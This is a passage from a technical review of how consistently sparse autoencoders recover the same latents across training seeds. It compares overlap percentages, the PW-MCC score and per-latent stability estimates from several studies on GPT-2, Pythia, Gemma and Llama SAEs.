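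If two SAEs have the same shape and the same seed, latent 500 starts with exactly the same direction in both. After training, the two copies may keep some of that similarity, or end up in similar places because they started together. Either effect would make the dictionaries look more alike than those from two independent runs. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about a study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The study's high match rates might show that features persist from one layer to the next in the language model, but the shared starting weights probably contributed too, and the public SAEs alone can't separate the two effects.

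A shared seed also limits how well the collection can be used to measure variation between training runs. Averaging scores over all its SAEs would not remove any effect of the seed that they have in common. The problem is less clear for SAEs of different widths. Their weight matrices have different shapes, so how much of their starting weights they share depends on how the code fills the matrices with random numbers.

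One can check whether two dictionaries had the same starting weights by comparing the numbers of their paired latents. If the dictionaries are independent, a latent's number is unrelated to its partner's, so only about one pair in the whole dictionary should share a number. None of the five example pairs in Paulo and Belrose's table shares one.

The same check raises doubts about a more recent study. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They print three example pairs of latents, and in two of them both latents have the same number (2782 and 1507). With tens of thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. One of these two pairs has an average similarity below 0.2, so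 the algorithm may have paired its latents only because of the shared starting weights.

### Near misses and the 0.7 cutoff

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. A latent at 0.69 counts as missing and one at 0.71 as shared, though they are almost the same. EleutherAI justifies the threshold by explaining that 0.7 excludes over 99 percent of the latents for which encoder and decoder matching give different partners. That is a sensible reason, but it comes from one pair of dictionaries on one small model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7 to compare GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes but 0.4 for Gemma Scope SAEs, based on exploratory analysis of each.

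Ghosh and colleagues show how much the similarity cutoff can matter. They used Paulo and Belrose's rule and also reported how often the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner, however weak the similarity.

| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
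| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

With 5 million tokens, most BatchTopK latents had an agreed partner, but nearly all of them failed the test because the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. The "2 percent shared" figure may therefore understate how related the two dictionaries are. However, the dictionaries probably shared a seed, and starting weights alone could make the encoder and decoder agree. For SAEs with different seeds, EleutherAI found that more than 30 percent of latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary had no agreed partner even without the cutoff.

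Whether a near miss should count depends on whether the two latents have the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on SAEs for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, recorded how the model's output changed, then repeated this with the latent's partner from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

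| Set-up | Pairs above 0.7 that passed | Other pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 512 | 0 of 2,048 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 1,338 | 0 of 1,222 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 of 2,016 | 0 of 544 |

None of the 3,814 pairs below the cutoff passed. Li also checked whether one latent's role was split among several in the other dictionary, by replacing the partner with a weighted combination of latents. With this change, at most 11 of the weaker pairs passed in any set-up. Many pairs above the cutoff failed too, so in these models a 0.7 cutoff overstates how many latents are interchangeable. Li notes that two latents can have similar directions but respond to different parts of an image, in which case removing them may have different effects.

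Li's result is good evidence against treating near misses as the same latent, at least for anyone who plans to remove or edit latents. The result may not hold for language models, and a near miss could still represent a related idea. A graded measure such as PW-MCC gives near misses partial credit by averaging the similarities.

### A useful decomposition or a list of true features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the language model uses. They attribute the differences between seeds to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. The starting weights determine which one a run reaches. The later version of the paper adds that TopK may make the differences between seeds worse, because a tiny change in the input can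 switch a latent on or off.

Larger dictionaries overlap less between runs. This contradicts the simplest version of the idea that a true list of features exists but is much longer than any dictionary, so each run finds a different part of it. In that version, each run picks N features at random from a list of M, and two runs share a fraction N/M, which rises with dictionary size. An overlap of 42 percent with 32,768 latents would imply a list of about 78,000 features. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* hypothesized that overlap would rise with width, but its results did not support this.

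A model could have a fixed set of true features even if few latents return when the dictionary is retrained. Leask and colleagues found that latents in large dictionaries often combine simpler ones. For example, a latent for Einstein breaks down into parts that include "scientist" and "Germany". If larger dictionaries have more room for such combinations, and each run learns different ones, overlap between runs could fall as dictionaries get wider even though the simpler features are the same every time. Low overlap is therefore strong evidence against treating one dictionary's latents as the model's true features, but weaker evidence that no such features exist.

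## A consistency score of 0.80 and how it fits with 30 percent overlap

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about retraining than Paulo and Belrose. They trained seven SAE architectures on Pythia-160M with three seeds each, and TopK had a consistency score of about 0.80. Paulo and Belrose also used TopK, but found that only 42 percent of latents reappeared on Pythia-160M and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B.

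The two figures measure different things and come from SAEs with different settings, which together can plausibly explain the gap. The two groups also disagree about which architecture is the most stable, which is harder to explain.

### An average with no cutoff

The score is the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). It pairs the latents of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the absolute cosine similarities of their decoder directions:

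PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) max_π Σ_i |cos(a_i, a′_π(i))|

Here n is the number of latents in each dictionary, and π can be any one-to-one pairing. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs.

Suppose two dictionaries of three latents each have these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
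| A3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.67 |

The best pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, so the PW-MCC is (0.98 + 0.75 + 0.67)/3 = 0.80. With a cutoff of 0.7, the dictionaries share two of three latents, or 67 percent. If all three similarities were 0.80, the PW-MCC would still be 0.80, but the share would be 100 percent. Similarities of 1.00, 0.69 and 0.69 would give almost the same PW-MCC, 0.79, but a share of 33 percent.

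Taking the absolute value counts A3 and B3 as a fairly good match even though they point in nearly opposite directions. This overstates the match for most SAEs, whose activations can't be negative, because the two latents would push the reconstruction in opposite directions. Strongly negative pairs are probably rare.

### Why two runs might agree

An SAE has more latents than the activations have dimensions, so without a limit on how many latents can be active, infinitely many dictionaries could reconstruct the same data. Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem from Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011).

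The theorem concerns data in which every point is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of d directions. The dictionary must meet the spark condition: two different combinations of at most k directions never produce the same point. This is equivalent to every set of 2k directions being linearly independent. The theorem shows that there is a set of

N = k × (d choose k)²

combinations for which only one dictionary can rebuild the resulting data with k directions per point, apart from changes in the order and scale of its directions. Hillar and Sommer require the spark condition only of the dictionary that generated the data, while Song and colleagues state it for both dictionaries.

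For the theorem to cover a TopK SAE, the SAE would have to meet these conditions:

- **Exact sparsity.** TopK guarantees this, since it never keeps more than k latents.
- **Almost no reconstruction error.** Researchers can measure this.
- **A successful round trip.** Decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result must return the original code. Researchers can test this on a sample of codes.
- **Sufficient data coverage.** The training data must include the N combinations. Nobody can check this on a real model, because it depends on the unknown features that generated the activations.

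The round trip guarantees the spark condition. If two different codes decoded to the same point, the encoder would return only one code for that point, so the round trip would fail for the other.

Real SAEs fall well short of these conditions. For the TopK SAE that scored about 0.80, with 16,384 latents and k = 20, N is about 10¹³³, while the training data contained 5 × 10⁸ tokens. The theorem doesn't establish that this many points are necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that a large enough random sample typically gives a unique answer. The reconstruction error also isn't close to zero. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAE with 32 active latents left 14 percent of the variance unexplained.

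Even if there is a unique best dictionary, training might not find it. Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result, that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents, but they have to assume both that the best solution is unique and that training approaches it. The many local optima that Paulo and Belrose blame for low overlap would violate the second assumption.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the consistency paper, claimed that TopK's training objective "directly optimizes for the mathematical prerequisites" of the theorem. The 2026 version more cautiously treats a high PW-MCC on a real model as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee.

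### Tests with known features

Song and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data, where they could compare the latents with the true features. They call this similarity GT-MCC, where GT stands for ground truth. It uses the same formula as PW-MCC, but when the dictionaries differ in size, it averages over only as many pairs as the smaller dictionary has features.

In the simplest test, each data point had eight dimensions and combined three of 16 features, and the SAE had 16 latents. TopK's recovery score was 0.97. The standard SAE, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, which may not be far above chance in so few dimensions. For both SAEs, agreement between runs (PW-MCC) rose and fell with recovery, so it was a good proxy for recovery. The test used 50,000 data points, about a nineteenth of the 940,800 in the theorem's formula, so TopK can succeed with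 far less data than the theorem requires.

Agreement was a worse guide when the SAE had the wrong number of latents:

| True features | Latents | Recovery (GT-MCC) | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAE learned several near-copies of each feature, and different runs produced different copies. PW-MCC can therefore be low even when every run has found the true features. Part of the gap between 0.95 recovery and 0.77 agreement comes from averaging, since recovery is the mean over only the 80 pairs in the best match and agreement is the mean over all 160 latents. If 80 latents agreed at 0.95, the other 80 would need to average only 0.59 to produce 0.77.

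With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores fell because the SAE couldn't represent every feature. Song and colleagues consider this case closer to a real language model, and made it more realistic by dividing the features into ten groups, some much more common than others. Common groups received more than their share of latents. By the fitted formula, the most common group appeared in 34 percent of the data and received about 36 of the 80 latents, while the rarest appeared in 3 percent and received fewer than two. Each group had 80 features, so different runs were unlikely to learn the same ones from the rarest group.

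Another experiment varied k on data where each point combined eight of 40 features. Recovery was best at k = 8 and fell faster below 8 than above it, so Song and colleagues recommend setting k to around 1.2 to 1.5 times the suspected true number. But the data had only eight dimensions, where any nine directions are linearly dependent, so the spark condition can't hold for k = 8 and the theorem doesn't explain this result. The advice is also in tension with results from real models, where a larger k makes TopK less stable.

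### Seven architectures on two language models

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens of the Pile. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) after layer 8. For each architecture, they tried six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. They repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and two seeds.

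A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent activates and how strongly. P-Anneal gradually changes the L1 penalty so that it more closely approximates the number of active latents. An asterisk marks a setting at the sparsest end of the range tested.

| Architecture | Pythia: PW-MCC | Pythia: best setting | Gemma: PW-MCC | Gemma: best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 20 active* | 0.790 | 80 active |
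| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 20 active* | 0.740 | 80 active |
| Gated | 0.737 | penalty 0.06 | 0.703 | penalty 0.04 |
| Matryoshka | 0.627 | 20 active* | 0.584 | 80 active |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | penalty 0.025* | 0.573 | penalty 0.025* |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 40 active | 0.741 | 40 active |
| Standard ReLU | 0.474 | penalty 0.06* | 0.572 | penalty 0.03 |

Chance differences between seeds are too small to explain this ranking. For TopK on Pythia, the paper's appendix gives both 0.8181 and 0.8188, probably the average over three pairs of runs and the value for one pair. The two values for each of three other architectures also differ by 0.001 or less. With so little noise, choosing the best of six settings can't have inflated the scores much through luck.

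The 0.80 score is a best case because it describes the most consistent setting, not a typical one. On Pythia, five of the seven architectures were most consistent at the sparsest setting, so even sparser SAEs might have scored higher.

### Frequent and rare latents

Latents that activate often are more consistent. Song and colleagues grouped the paired latents of two TopK dictionaries on Pythia by activation frequency, using the lower of the two frequencies in each pair.

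| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The rise from 0.514 to 0.964 is large, but the extreme groups contain very few latents. The counts and standard deviations in the table imply that differences between the five groups account for only about 6 percent of the variance in similarity, while the other 94 percent is among latents with similar frequencies. Frequency alone is therefore a weak predictor of whether a particular latent will reappear, which helps explain how Paulo and Belrose could find many unmatched latents that activate more often than the typical shared one.

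Rare latents also lower TopK's overall score only slightly. If the two rarest groups were as consistent as the middle one, the average would rise by 0.017. The standard SAE had many more latents that rarely or never activated, and these lowered its average much more.

### From an average to a share

Song and colleagues also grouped 16,383 pairs from the TopK dictionaries by similarity, and 83 percent were above 0.58. Given the counts in each group and the average of 0.82, between 54 and 83 percent of the pairs were above 0.7. The lower limit assumes that every pair below 0.58 is as similar as its group allows, and that the rest are either just under 0.7 or identical. Paulo and Belrose's rule also tests the encoder, which could lower the share, but it would probably still be above their 42 percent.

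An overlap percentage can also be converted into a range for the average score. Paulo and Belrose's pairs averaged 0.72 when the encoder and decoder agreed and 0.33 when they didn't. They must have agreed for at least 42 percent of pairs, because 42 percent of latents were shared and they agree for every shared latent. If those averages hold for the decoder alone, the overall average was between 0.49 and 0.72. This is lower than 0.82, but much closer to it than one might expect from 42 percent overlap.

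Differences in training could account for the rest. Song and colleagues' dictionaries had half as many latents, and smaller dictionaries overlap more. They also had only 20 active latents per token (k = 20), and stability can depend heavily on k. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64 percent of latents were stable at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256.

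The source of the activations differs too. Paulo and Belrose used the output of a single feedforward layer, which is only one contribution to the residual stream. On two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM, they found more overlap for feedforward outputs than for the residual stream, but not on Pythia. Training length can't explain the gap, because their SAEs trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have favoured them.

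The 30 percent figure comes from Llama SAEs, which were trained on a larger language model and have eight times as many latents as Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs. Their Gemma SAEs are a closer comparison, with half as many latents as the Llama SAEs. The TopK average of 0.79 for the Gemma SAEs guarantees that at least (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 30 percent, of pairs have a similarity of 0.7 or more. The real share is probably much higher, but the average alone can't show that.

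The share above 0.7 also leaves out some agreement. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe the latents in 20 pairs from each similarity group and rate how alike the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with similarity above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58. One pair in the lower group got a 9 because both latents responded to the word "yellow". Paulo and Belrose's rule would count both latents as missing, though such cases are exceptions.

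### TopK or ReLU?

Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent architecture and standard ReLU the least consistent, on both language models. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite order on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. The first version of the consistency paper obscured this conflict by describing the 30 percent overlap as a result for standard SAEs, although it came from TopK SAEs. The 2026 version drops that description but doesn't resolve the conflict.

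Other studies support Paulo and Belrose's results. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) trained SAEs with three seeds and found that L1-penalised SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs throughout. Gerasimov and colleagues made a closer comparison on layer 7 of GPT-2, using 16,384 latents, the same number Song and colleagues used on Pythia. Gerasimov's group calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs.

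| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% |

Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain ReLU's lead. With 91 active latents, ReLU explained almost as much variance as TopK did with 32, yet it had many more stable latents. A smaller k probably wouldn't put TopK ahead. If its trend from 64 to 32 active latents continued, about 70 percent of its latents would be stable at k = 20, still fewer than for ReLU.

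The choice between an average and a cutoff also probably doesn't explain the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same order at every cutoff they tried. When Paulo and Belrose varied a TopK SAE's width, sparsity and training length, its average similarity followed the same trends as the share above the cutoff. The encoder test can't be responsible, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, as PW-MCC does.

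Dead latents are a better candidate. PW-MCC includes them, and a direction that was never trained is unlikely to match anything. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives dead latents, and only 0.3 percent of their ReLU latents at the sparser setting almost never reappeared. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had a cluster of pairs with similarities near zero, which they attribute to dead latents. The decoder directions in that SAE could also shrink during training, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues kept their lengths fixed. PW-MCC gives a direction full weight even if it has shrunk until it contributes almost nothing.

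But dead latents would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If they had an average similarity of 0.1 and the live ones matched as well as TopK's, nearly half of the standard SAE's latents on Pythia would have to be dead. If dead latents were the explanation, a weaker penalty should also have raised the score, since it usually leaves fewer latents dead, but the score was highest with the strongest penalty.

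The language model may also matter. JumpReLU's score rose from 0.495 on Pythia to 0.741 on Gemma, which moved it from sixth place to second. A ranking that changes this much between two models could also change on GPT-2.

A team could first recalculate PW-MCC on Song and colleagues' dictionaries using only the live latents, which requires no training. If ReLU then scored higher than TopK, dead latents would be the explanation. If it didn't, the team could train both architectures with both groups' recipes on both Pythia and GPT-2, keeping the width, number of tokens and average number of active latents the same. With three seeds for each combination, that makes 24 runs. Song and colleagues needed less than two days on one A100 per SAE, so the experiment should take at most about 48 GPU-days.

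The results should include several measures for the same dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) already reports the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's double test. It also filters out latents whose encoder and decoder directions have collapsed or barely align.

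### When to report consistency

Song and colleagues recommend reporting PW-MCC, alongside reconstruction and sparsity, for papers that propose or benchmark SAE architectures and for SAEs that other researchers will reuse. In their experience, two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate. A team using an established architecture for a single project may reasonably use its compute for longer training or more settings instead. If it does, it should acknowledge the missing consistency score as a limitation.

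PW-MCC is less suitable as the only basis for choosing a sparsity setting. Song and colleagues suggest using it this way because reconstruction always improves as more latents become active, and they saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK results do show a trade-off, so choosing the highest PW-MCC would favour the sparser SAE even if it missed information the researchers needed.

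Song and colleagues also warn that consistency doesn't show faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the language model computes. Two identical runs with the same seed would have a PW-MCC of 1 even if their latents were useless for explaining the model. Using different seeds rules out this case, but a training method could still produce the same error in every run. A low score can also be misleading, since rare latents are less consistent on average. Song and colleagues give the example of features for low-resource languages or minority groups, which researchers might wrongly dismiss because they vary between runs.

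## How often each latent returns across 96 dictionaries

PW-MCC and the overlap percentage each summarise a pair of dictionaries, so neither gives the chance that a particular latent would return after retraining. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries, enough to estimate that chance for each latent. They found that latents that rarely return contribute little to reconstruction, and that different runs may cover the same region of activation space with different directions. These findings are reassuring for claims about whole dictionaries, but much less so for claims about named latents.

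### Ninety-five comparisons for each latent

Each of the 96 dictionaries is a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. They were trained on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, using the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so only the starting weights differ.

One dictionary serves as the anchor. For each of its latents, the procedure finds the latent in another dictionary with the most similar decoder direction, and counts a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. It repeats this for all 95 other dictionaries. If anchor latent i has X_i matches, its estimated reappearance probability is

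p̂_i = X_i / 95

A latent with matches in 57 of the 95 other dictionaries gets an estimate of 0.60. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

The rule compares only directions, so a match could be a different latent that happens to point the same way. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* checked this on Pythia-70M. Across tokens, the activations of stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their matches, and at most 0.03 with those of the latents second closest in direction. On that model, at least, matched latents usually respond to the same text.

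### What two or three seeds can show

If the seeds are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the latent's true reappearance probability and N is the number of comparisons. With 95 comparisons, this is at most 0.05. The table shows how quickly the precision falls with fewer dictionaries. The last column gives the value of p at which a perfect record would have a 5 percent chance, so much lower values are implausible.

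| Dictionaries trained | Comparisons | Standard error if p = 0.75 | Chance of a perfect record if p = 0.75 | Lowest plausible p after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 56% | 0.22 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.15 | 10% | 0.69 |
| 96 | 95 | 0.04 | Almost 0 | 0.97 |

With three dictionaries, a latent that has a match in both of the others gets an estimated probability of 1. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though the true probability could easily be 0.5.

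The share of latents that count as "stable" also depends on the number of seeds. The average reappearance probability in the GPT-2 experiment is about 0.75, so a team with two dictionaries would find a match for about 75 percent of latents. *Neighbor Crowding* uses three seeds and counts a latent as stable if it has a match in both other seeds. The published averages and shares imply that between 64 and 73 percent of the GPT-2 latents would be stable under that rule. With 95 comparisons, the stable share is 52 percent. The training recipe is the same in all three cases, so stable shares from studies with different numbers of seeds aren't directly comparable.

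Even with 95 comparisons, borderline cases remain uncertain. A latent with a true match probability of exactly 0.95 has about an even chance of reaching the 91 matches it needs.

### Two peaks and the latents between them

The estimates have a large peak near 1, for latents that return in nearly every run, and a smaller one near 0, for latents that return in almost none. About 52 percent of latents are stable and 10 percent are unstable. The other 38 percent lie in between and must average about 0.6, given the overall mean of 0.75. A typical dictionary therefore contains several thousand latents whose return in another run depends on chance.

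Unstable latents are a small share of any one dictionary but a large share of what the recipe can produce. Each dictionary has about 1,600 of them, and each can appear in at most five of the 96 dictionaries, so together the dictionaries contain at least 30,000 distinct unstable latents, compared with fewer than 10,000 stable ones. This count is rough because two latents can both match a third without matching each other.

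A stricter similarity cutoff lowers the share of stable latents and raises the share of unstable ones for every type of SAE tested. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that reasonable changes to the cutoffs preserve their main trends but change the size and membership of the two groups.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for what appears to be the same GPT-2 set-up. One table reports 52.2 percent of latents as stable and 9.8 percent as unstable, while another reports 44.7 and 8.0 percent. With 16,384 latents, the standard error from sampling latents would be 0.4 percentage points for the stable share, too small to explain a gap of 7.5 points. The second table may use fewer seeds or slightly different training, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

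### Other models, widths and types of SAE

The second of those tables covers three language models, with three layers and three dictionary sizes for each. These are its results for the smallest and largest dictionaries:

| Language model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
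| | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

Every set-up has both stable and unstable latents, but the proportions vary widely. The stable share fell as dictionaries grew in seven of the nine rows, consistent with the earlier finding that larger dictionaries overlap less, but it rose in the early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. The decline was mostly less steep than for the Gemini SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

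Layer 7 of Pythia stands out because almost half of the latents in the largest dictionary are unstable. Dead latents could cause this jump, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

As the previous section described, ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed activations less well. JumpReLU was also more stable than TopK, but matched its reconstruction. Both explained 90.2 percent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80. Of JumpReLU's latents, 60 percent were stable and 4 percent unstable, compared with 50 percent and 12 percent for TopK. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels, had 72 percent stable latents but explained only 87.6 percent of the variance.

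As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of similarity cutoffs, and most latents became unstable. Explanation scores could still be high, so they would not have revealed the problem. In their ICML abstract, they recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random-weight result supports using it as a null check. Filtering individual latents is harder, because few teams can train enough dictionaries to distinguish a latent that returns with probability 0.95 from one that returns with probability 0.6.

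### What separates stable from unstable latents

Stable latents activate on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. To test whether stable latents also matter more, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and measured the damage. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency. This overcorrects, since 4 × 0.18 is 0.72, about 1.6 times 0.44.

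Removing unstable latents still barely changed the variance explained, whereas removing far fewer stable latents lowered it substantially. When Gerasimov and colleagues fed the reconstructions with latents removed back into GPT-2, its next-token prediction loss rose modestly without the unstable latents and much more without the stable ones. They repeated each random selection ten times, so an unlucky choice of latents probably doesn't explain the difference.

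These results are average effects over ordinary text, so a latent that activates on one token in 10,000 can hardly change them, even if it is crucial on that token. Low average impact is a good reason not to worry about reconstruction, but it only weakly justifies dismissing a particular rare latent.

Descriptions of unstable latents also tend to be about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor" or "wr", while descriptions of stable latents more often cover phrases, grammar and meaning, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among latents with explanation scores above 0.7, the word "substring" appears in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4 and 32 percent. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups from the descriptions alone with 88 percent accuracy. That test used 100 descriptions, half from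 each group, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 80 to 93 percent.

Stable latents also have higher explanation scores on the SAEBench test. A perfect score is about 4.5 times as common among them as among unstable latents. A modest difference in accuracy can produce this ratio, because a perfect score takes 14 correct answers in a row. If the scorer were right 86 percent of the time for every stable latent, 12 percent of them would get a perfect score. An accuracy of 77 percent for every unstable latent would then give a ratio of about 4.5.

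Keeping only latents that score above 0.7 barely improves the odds that a chosen latent will return. The whole dictionary has about 5.3 stable latents for each unstable one. Among latents that score above 0.7, 6,547 are stable and 1,020 are unstable, a ratio of 6.4.

### Different axes for the same plane

An unstable latent could be pure noise, or it could be one of several ways to represent something real. On a flat map, for example, one training run might learn the directions north and east, while another learns northeast and northwest. Either pair can describe every point on the map if negative amounts are allowed, even though the two pairs have no direction in common.

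In this example, the nearest directions are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.707, so they would just pass the 0.7 cutoff. Disagreement about axes makes more directions miss the cutoff in higher dimensions. A direction equally close to all r perpendicular axes has a similarity of 1/√r with each, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.22 in twenty.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such shared regions with the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions fills:

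ER = exp(−Σ_k q_k log q_k)

Here q_k is the k-th singular value of the matrix of directions, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the directions spread evenly over m dimensions, the effective rank is m. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. With equal numbers of latents, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents (65 percent of 768) and about 620 for stable ones (81 percent). Unstable latents are more concentrated, but they still spread over far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

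Gerasimov and colleagues next tested whether the region is the same in every run. They took the r most important dimensions of one dictionary's unstable latents and measured how much of another dictionary's unstable latents those dimensions captured. The result was nearly as much as the other dictionary's own top r dimensions captured. Some agreement is inevitable when r is large, since 500 random dimensions would capture about 65 percent of any direction's squared length. Close agreement at small r is therefore more persuasive.

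A synthetic experiment tested whether shared regions could cause instability. The data came from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, and each data point was the sum of eight features. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

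A free choice of axes within the plane can't alone explain so low a figure. The directions in the plane that have a similarity of at least 0.7 to a given latent span about a quarter of a circle. If the second run had 20 latents pointing in random directions around the plane, a latent from the first run would have no match only 0.3 percent of the time (0.75²⁰). The learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane or bunch together within it. The experiment still shows that individual latents can be unreliable even when the data contain a fixed set of features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

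### Concepts that need several dimensions

A related explanation is that some concepts don't fit on a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined curved structures in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and years form a helix. SAEs usually covered such a shape with many latents, each responding to one part of it. On the helix of years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

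A circle can be divided in many ways. One run might learn a latent for the whole weekend, while another learns Saturday and Sunday separately. Both would reconstruct the activations well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different starting weights can therefore lead to "different but equally valid decompositions".

Their evidence for this is indirect, because they compared SAEs of different architectures rather than retrained copies of one SAE. The latents' directions aligned only weakly between architectures, but the alignment was strong when the comparison was restricted to activations from one curved structure. This fits the idea that SAEs preserve the structure's shape while dividing it differently, but it doesn't measure how much of the variation between seeds the idea explains.

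The GPT-2 results also fit this explanation poorly. If curved concepts such as dates and colours were the main cause of instability, descriptions of unstable latents should often mention them. Most are about spelling instead, while broad semantic groups are more common among stable latents. Spelling could itself be a curved concept, with thousands of possible word beginnings sharing a limited number of dimensions, but neither study tests this.

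### Does a shared region rescue a named latent?

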